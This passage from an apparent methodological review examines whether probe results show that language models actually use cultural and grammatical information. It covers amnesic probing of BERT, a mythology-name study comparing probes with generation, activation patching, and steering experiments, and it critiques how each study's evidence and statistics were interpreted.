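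Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the recurrent network started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to rank job applications could encode information about nationality just because the general model it was built from did. Finding nationality with a probe would be a reason to test whether it affects the rankings, but wouldn't show that it does.

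### Removing a property and measuring the output

A more direct test is to erase the property and see whether the model gets worse at its own task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) call this *Amnesic Probing*. They used iterative nullspace projection to erase one grammatical property at a time from the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, then had it predict words from what was left.

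As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority class | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
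| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Parts of speech clearly matter for word prediction, because erasing them did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is less informative, because erasing them removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as destructive. In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%, so erasing them must have removed other information too.

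They found practically no rank correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction (0.085, p = 0.87), but this is limited evidence because it rests on six properties and on raw accuracy. The named-entity probe has the highest accuracy but beats its majority-class baseline by only seven points. Ranking the properties by their margin over the baseline instead raises the correlation with the fall in word prediction to 0.77, though six properties are too few to establish that either.

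The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model doesn't always use what a probe can read, since one counterexample is enough to show this. The probe beat its baseline by about 25 points on both kinds of boundary, yet erasing them didn't hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last. When they instead hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing the boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% for one kind and 56.2% for the other, slightly more than random removal did. A claim that a model uses an attribute should therefore name the layer and the task.

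### From recognising a name to producing it

The mythology study by Chelombitko and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to compare a culture probe with the model's own answers. The probe got 79% of the cultures right on average, compared with 60% for a classifier that used only spelling. The researchers then asked the same 18 models for the names, with questions such as "In Finnish mythology, what is the name of the supreme sky god?" They asked each question in five wordings and counted it as correct if at least three answers contained the right name or something close to it. On average, the models answered 26% of the questions correctly.

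Part of this gap could come from the number of possible answers. A random guess among ten cultures is right 10% of the time, while a guess among all possible names is almost never right. Chelombitko and colleagues therefore added a multiple-choice test, in which the options were the ten names that fill the same role in the ten traditions. Guessing is also right 10% of the time on this test, and knowing which names belong to sky gods, for instance, doesn't help when all ten do. The models chose correctly 67% of the time.

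| Model | Probe: culture from name | Selection: name from ten options | Generation: name without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mean of all 18 models | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

Accuracy falls 53 points from the probe to free generation, with 12 points lost between the probe and selection and 41 between selection and generation. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that most of the loss occurs when the model generates the name, and they attribute the failure to the unembedding, the final step that turns a hidden state into scores for possible next tokens.

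But five of the 18 models select the right name more often than their probe identifies the culture, by as much as 27 points, so the three scores don't measure successive losses of the same information. A linear probe trained on 216 names evidently misses a good deal of information that the model can use. Across all 18 models, the correlation between probe accuracy and generation accuracy is about −0.2, because the four Gemma models combine weak probes with comparatively good answers. Without them, the correlation is about 0.75.

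The researchers also report that 49% of the errors on Roman multiple-choice questions went to the Greek figure in the same role, which they interpret as a collapse onto the dominant tradition. With 27 Roman figures and an accuracy of 0.59, that is only about five such errors per model. Five of the Roman figures also share their Greek counterparts' names, so if a shared name was listed twice among the options, some of these errors could be the right name under the wrong letter.

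### What the four-way split can show

Chelombitko and colleagues sort every name by whether the probe identified its culture and whether the model produced it in free generation. They give the average share for two of the four groups, and the other two follow approximately from the probe's accuracy:

| | Model produces the right name | Model produces a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Probe identifies the culture | Preserved: about 14% | Decoding-suppressed: 65% |
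| Probe predicts another culture | Surface luck: about 3% | Representationally flat: 18% |

The decoding-suppressed group, the names that the probe gets right and the model doesn't, is the largest in every model, and the researchers treat it as their main evidence. But pairing an easy test with a hard one always produces a large group of this kind. If the probe is right about 79% of the names and the model produces 26%, at least 53% must fall in this group.

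It is more informative to compare the model's accuracy on names the probe gets right with its accuracy on names the probe gets wrong. On these averages, the two hardly differ, and the model produced the right name in roughly one case in six either way. The decoding-suppressed group would still contain about 65% of the names if the probe's and the model's results were unrelated. Averaging over models may hide a link within each of them, again because of the Gemma models. Anyone could check this with the predictions the researchers have released for every name.

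The table also implies that the models produced only about 17% of the names, not 26%. The split probably used an earlier scoring of the answers, since the paper mentions one elsewhere. The size of the largest group is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, though it would still be the largest.

### A difference in direction

Even with the number of options matched, the probe and the model work in opposite directions. The probe predicts a culture from a name, while the model has to produce a name from a culture and a role to answer the question. A model can be capable of the first without the second, just as a person can recognise a language without being able to speak it.

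Suppose we replaced the probe with the letter classifier, and its correct answers were unrelated to the model's. About 44% of the names would then count as "decoding-suppressed", even though the classifier contains no knowledge of mythology, such as the names of Finnish gods, that a model could fail to decode.

The hidden states also differ between the two prompts. The probe reads them while the model processes "Ukko embodies the role of …", which includes the name, but the question about the Finnish sky god requires the model to retrieve it. The probe's success on the first prompt doesn't show that the hidden states for the second ever contain "Ukko", so the unembedding may not be where the name is lost.

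Other results in the study fit this explanation. Chelombitko and colleagues used a logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the hidden states at earlier layers to see which token they would produce. In every model, the first token of the right name did not become the top candidate for 5% of the questions until the last eighth of the layers. Most models didn't reach 25% at any layer. If models usually formed the right name and then replaced it, one might expect the name to appear in earlier layers and then disappear. The lens can miss information in middle layers, though, because the model didn't learn to produce tokens from those layers.

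The wrong answers don't look like suppression by a famous name either. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its five wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. If the model encoded Ukko but always answered Zeus, its wrong answers would match far more often, so these look more like guesses. Chelombitko and colleagues report that CultureScope, a 2025 study, also found that models hold less knowledge of less-documented cultures, which would explain failures without suppression.

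### The case for a failure at output

The multiple-choice test best answers the objection about direction because, like free generation, it gives the model a culture and a role and requires a name. Phi-4 chooses correctly 86% of the time but produces only 31% of the names unaided, so missing links between names and cultures can't explain all its failures. Choosing a name is also the model's own behaviour, so it is better evidence of use than any probe.

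However, a model can solve the multiple-choice test by going from name to culture, as the probe does. It can identify the culture of each of the ten names and choose the one that matches the question. It can also eliminate Zeus, Thor and other familiar names until only one is left. Neither strategy requires retrieving Ukko from a description. The 41-point gap between selection and generation may therefore be the well-known gap between recognising something and recalling it.

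A different experiment supports the researchers' conclusion better, at least for some names. They asked the same questions in a language associated with each culture, such as Finnish or Hindi. The share of names the model produced in either English or that language was 8 points higher than the share it produced in the better of the two alone. A control with additional English wordings indicates that the gain came from changing the language, not from asking more times. If a model produces a name when asked in Finnish but not in English, it had stored the name, and the English question failed to retrieve it.

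This shows a retrieval failure for roughly one name in 12. It also shows why "at the output" may be too narrow a description, since the language of the question affects every layer. For the remaining names, the study can't distinguish names the model has stored but can't retrieve from names it never learned to connect with the role.

### What activation patching adds

The evidence so far comes from comparing a probe's predictions with the model's answers, whereas activation patching changes the hidden states. Chelombitko and colleagues ran a model on two questions about the same role in different cultures, such as the Greek and the Finnish sky god. They copied the hidden state at one layer from the Greek run into the Finnish run, then checked whether the model now scored "Zeus" higher than "Ukko" as the next word.

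At the best layer, the copied state made the model prefer the other culture's name in 40% to 95% of cases, with a median of 75%. The hidden state therefore affects which culture's name the model prefers, which a probe cannot show. The best layers were in the last quarter of the network, which the researchers take as further evidence that culture is encoded early and connected to the output late.

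We should expect a late effect whatever the model has learned. The model computes its next word from the last hidden state, so copying that state from the Greek question must produce the Greek answer. In six of the models, the effect peaks at the last layer, where the result shows little more than that they give Zeus a higher probability than Ukko when asked about Greece. Patching also replaces the entire hidden state, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the particular directions the probe found. It also doesn't test whether a Finnish name was available before the last layers.

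The experiment was small, with 20 pairs of questions per model and only every fourth layer tested. A rate of 75% means 15 of the 20 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 89%. One of the 18 models, Qwen-3.6-27B, showed no effect because its first word was always "Here". The researchers replaced its result with an estimate from the logit lens, so the patching evidence covers 17 models.

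### Value directions in GYROval

Didenko and colleagues used a more targeted intervention on the value choices in GYROval. For each model, they took the difference between the average hidden states for its two kinds of answer, such as emancipative and obedient. They then wrote this difference into the hidden states at one layer and counted how often the model reversed its choice.

At the best layer, between 50% and 100% of the choices reversed, depending on the model and the axis. The researchers conclude that the decodable directions causally affect the choices. But with only two options, an edit that scrambled the input would also reverse about half of the answers, and Gemma's 50% on the sacred–secular axis is no higher than that. Scrambling alone would not explain the higher rates. They could come from the value direction or from a push towards one of the two option letters, which is a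 real possibility because the emancipative or secular option usually came second.

Several details make the value explanation less certain:

- In three of the four models, the edit worked best at or near the input layer, while the probes mostly did best much later. Gemma's probe for obedient and emancipative choices peaked at layer 40, for example, but the edit worked best at layer 0.
- The researchers had set aside 40 scenarios on which all models agreed, which could have shown whether the edit affects unrelated choices, but they never extracted hidden states for them.
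- T-lite's direction reversed Qwen3's choices in 7 of 8 scenarios on one axis and 9 of 9 on the other, although the two models' value directions were almost at right angles (cosines of 0.009 and 0.006). If Qwen3 represents these values along its own direction, it's odd that an unrelated direction works so well.

The transfers between models also rest on very few scenarios. Qwen3's direction reversed only one of nine sacred–secular choices in T-lite, while T-lite's direction reversed all nine in Qwen3. That difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), but the 95% interval for nine out of nine starts at 70%. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown specificity or proved that these signals govern the models' choices when nobody intervenes.

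### When naming the culture helps

A prompt can also reveal knowledge that a model has but doesn't use. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

The questions used to measure this effect had one American and one local answer, such as which of two names is more likely. In the explicit version, the prompt said where the user lived. In the implicit version, only the language of the question indicated the culture. The explicit–implicit gap is accuracy on the explicit version minus accuracy on the implicit version. Across Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, it ranged from 7 points (GPT-4o in Turkish) to 68 points (Aya-8B in Bengali). Adding one local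 word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, narrowed most of the gaps, and Aya-8B's fell to 28 points.

This is stronger evidence of unused knowledge than a probe result, because the same model answers the same question correctly once it has the context. However, one option is always American, so a model could succeed by choosing the non-American one even if it has learned little about Turkey or Bangladesh.

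Veselovsky and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B. They subtracted the average state for prompts without the cultural context from the average for prompts with it, and added the difference while the model answered. The table shows the share of local answers:

| Questions | Language alone | Vector from all tasks | Vector from name questions only | Culture stated in the prompt |
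|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 47% | 87% | 90% | 100% |
| Names | 55% | 73% | 77% | 91% |
| General cultural questions written by a model | 48% | 61% | 62% | 84% |
| CulturalBench, an existing test | 74% | 79% | 80% | 88% |

A vector calculated from name questions also worked for cities, so it isn't just a preference for particular names. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it moved the answers towards America. Random damage wouldn't push answers in opposite directions, so this result is more convincing than GYROval's reversals. The vector may still partly mean "not American", because an average of the vectors for other cultures also raised the share of local answers for a culture left out of it, from 56% to 68% for Turkey. But there was a similar improvement when the options came from several different cultures, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

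Steering also lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points on a general knowledge test and by 8 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Stating the culture in the prompt was more effective than steering but made open-ended stories more alike and more stereotyped.

These results concern a different failure from the one in the pumpkin example, so they don't confirm that cultural failures occur at the output. In the pumpkin example, the model doesn't apply the right culture until someone names it. The mythology questions already name the culture, and the models still produce only 26% of the names, so their failure to answer "Ukko" doesn't come from uncertainty about which country the user means.

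### What evidence would show use

The simplest test missing from the mythology study is to ask the models which tradition a figure such as Ukko belongs to. Like the probe, the models would then go from name to tradition, with the same number of options. If a model answered about as accurately as its probe, nothing would be lost at the output on this task, and the low score in free generation would reflect a problem with recall. If it did much worse, the case for a decoding failure would be far stronger. Researchers could also supply the first letter of a missing name. If a model then produced the whole name more often than it could by guessing from the letter and language alone, it must have stored the name.

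To show that a model uses a cultural direction, researchers have to intervene on that direction while the model performs the behaviour being studied. They could find the direction that separates Finnish from Greek questions using one set of roles, then swap only the component along that direction between Finnish and Greek questions about other roles. If the model uses the direction, its answers to the Finnish questions should change to the corresponding Greek names. A change of answer alone isn't enough, because damaging the hidden state would also change the answers. Changes of the same size along random directions should have much less effect, and answers to questions unrelated to culture should stay the same.

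Erasing the direction, with the same controls as in amnesic probing, is a useful additional test. A clear effect is easier to interpret than no effect, because if nothing changes, the model may not use the information at that layer, or it may have a copy elsewhere or read the information nonlinearly.

Dedicated sentence encoders produce no text, so testing whether an attribute is used means testing whether it affects the task the embeddings serve. In a search through job applications, for instance, researchers could erase nationality from the embeddings and see whether the ranking of equally qualified applicants changes. They could also change only the nationality in an application and compare its rank before and after, which requires no probe.
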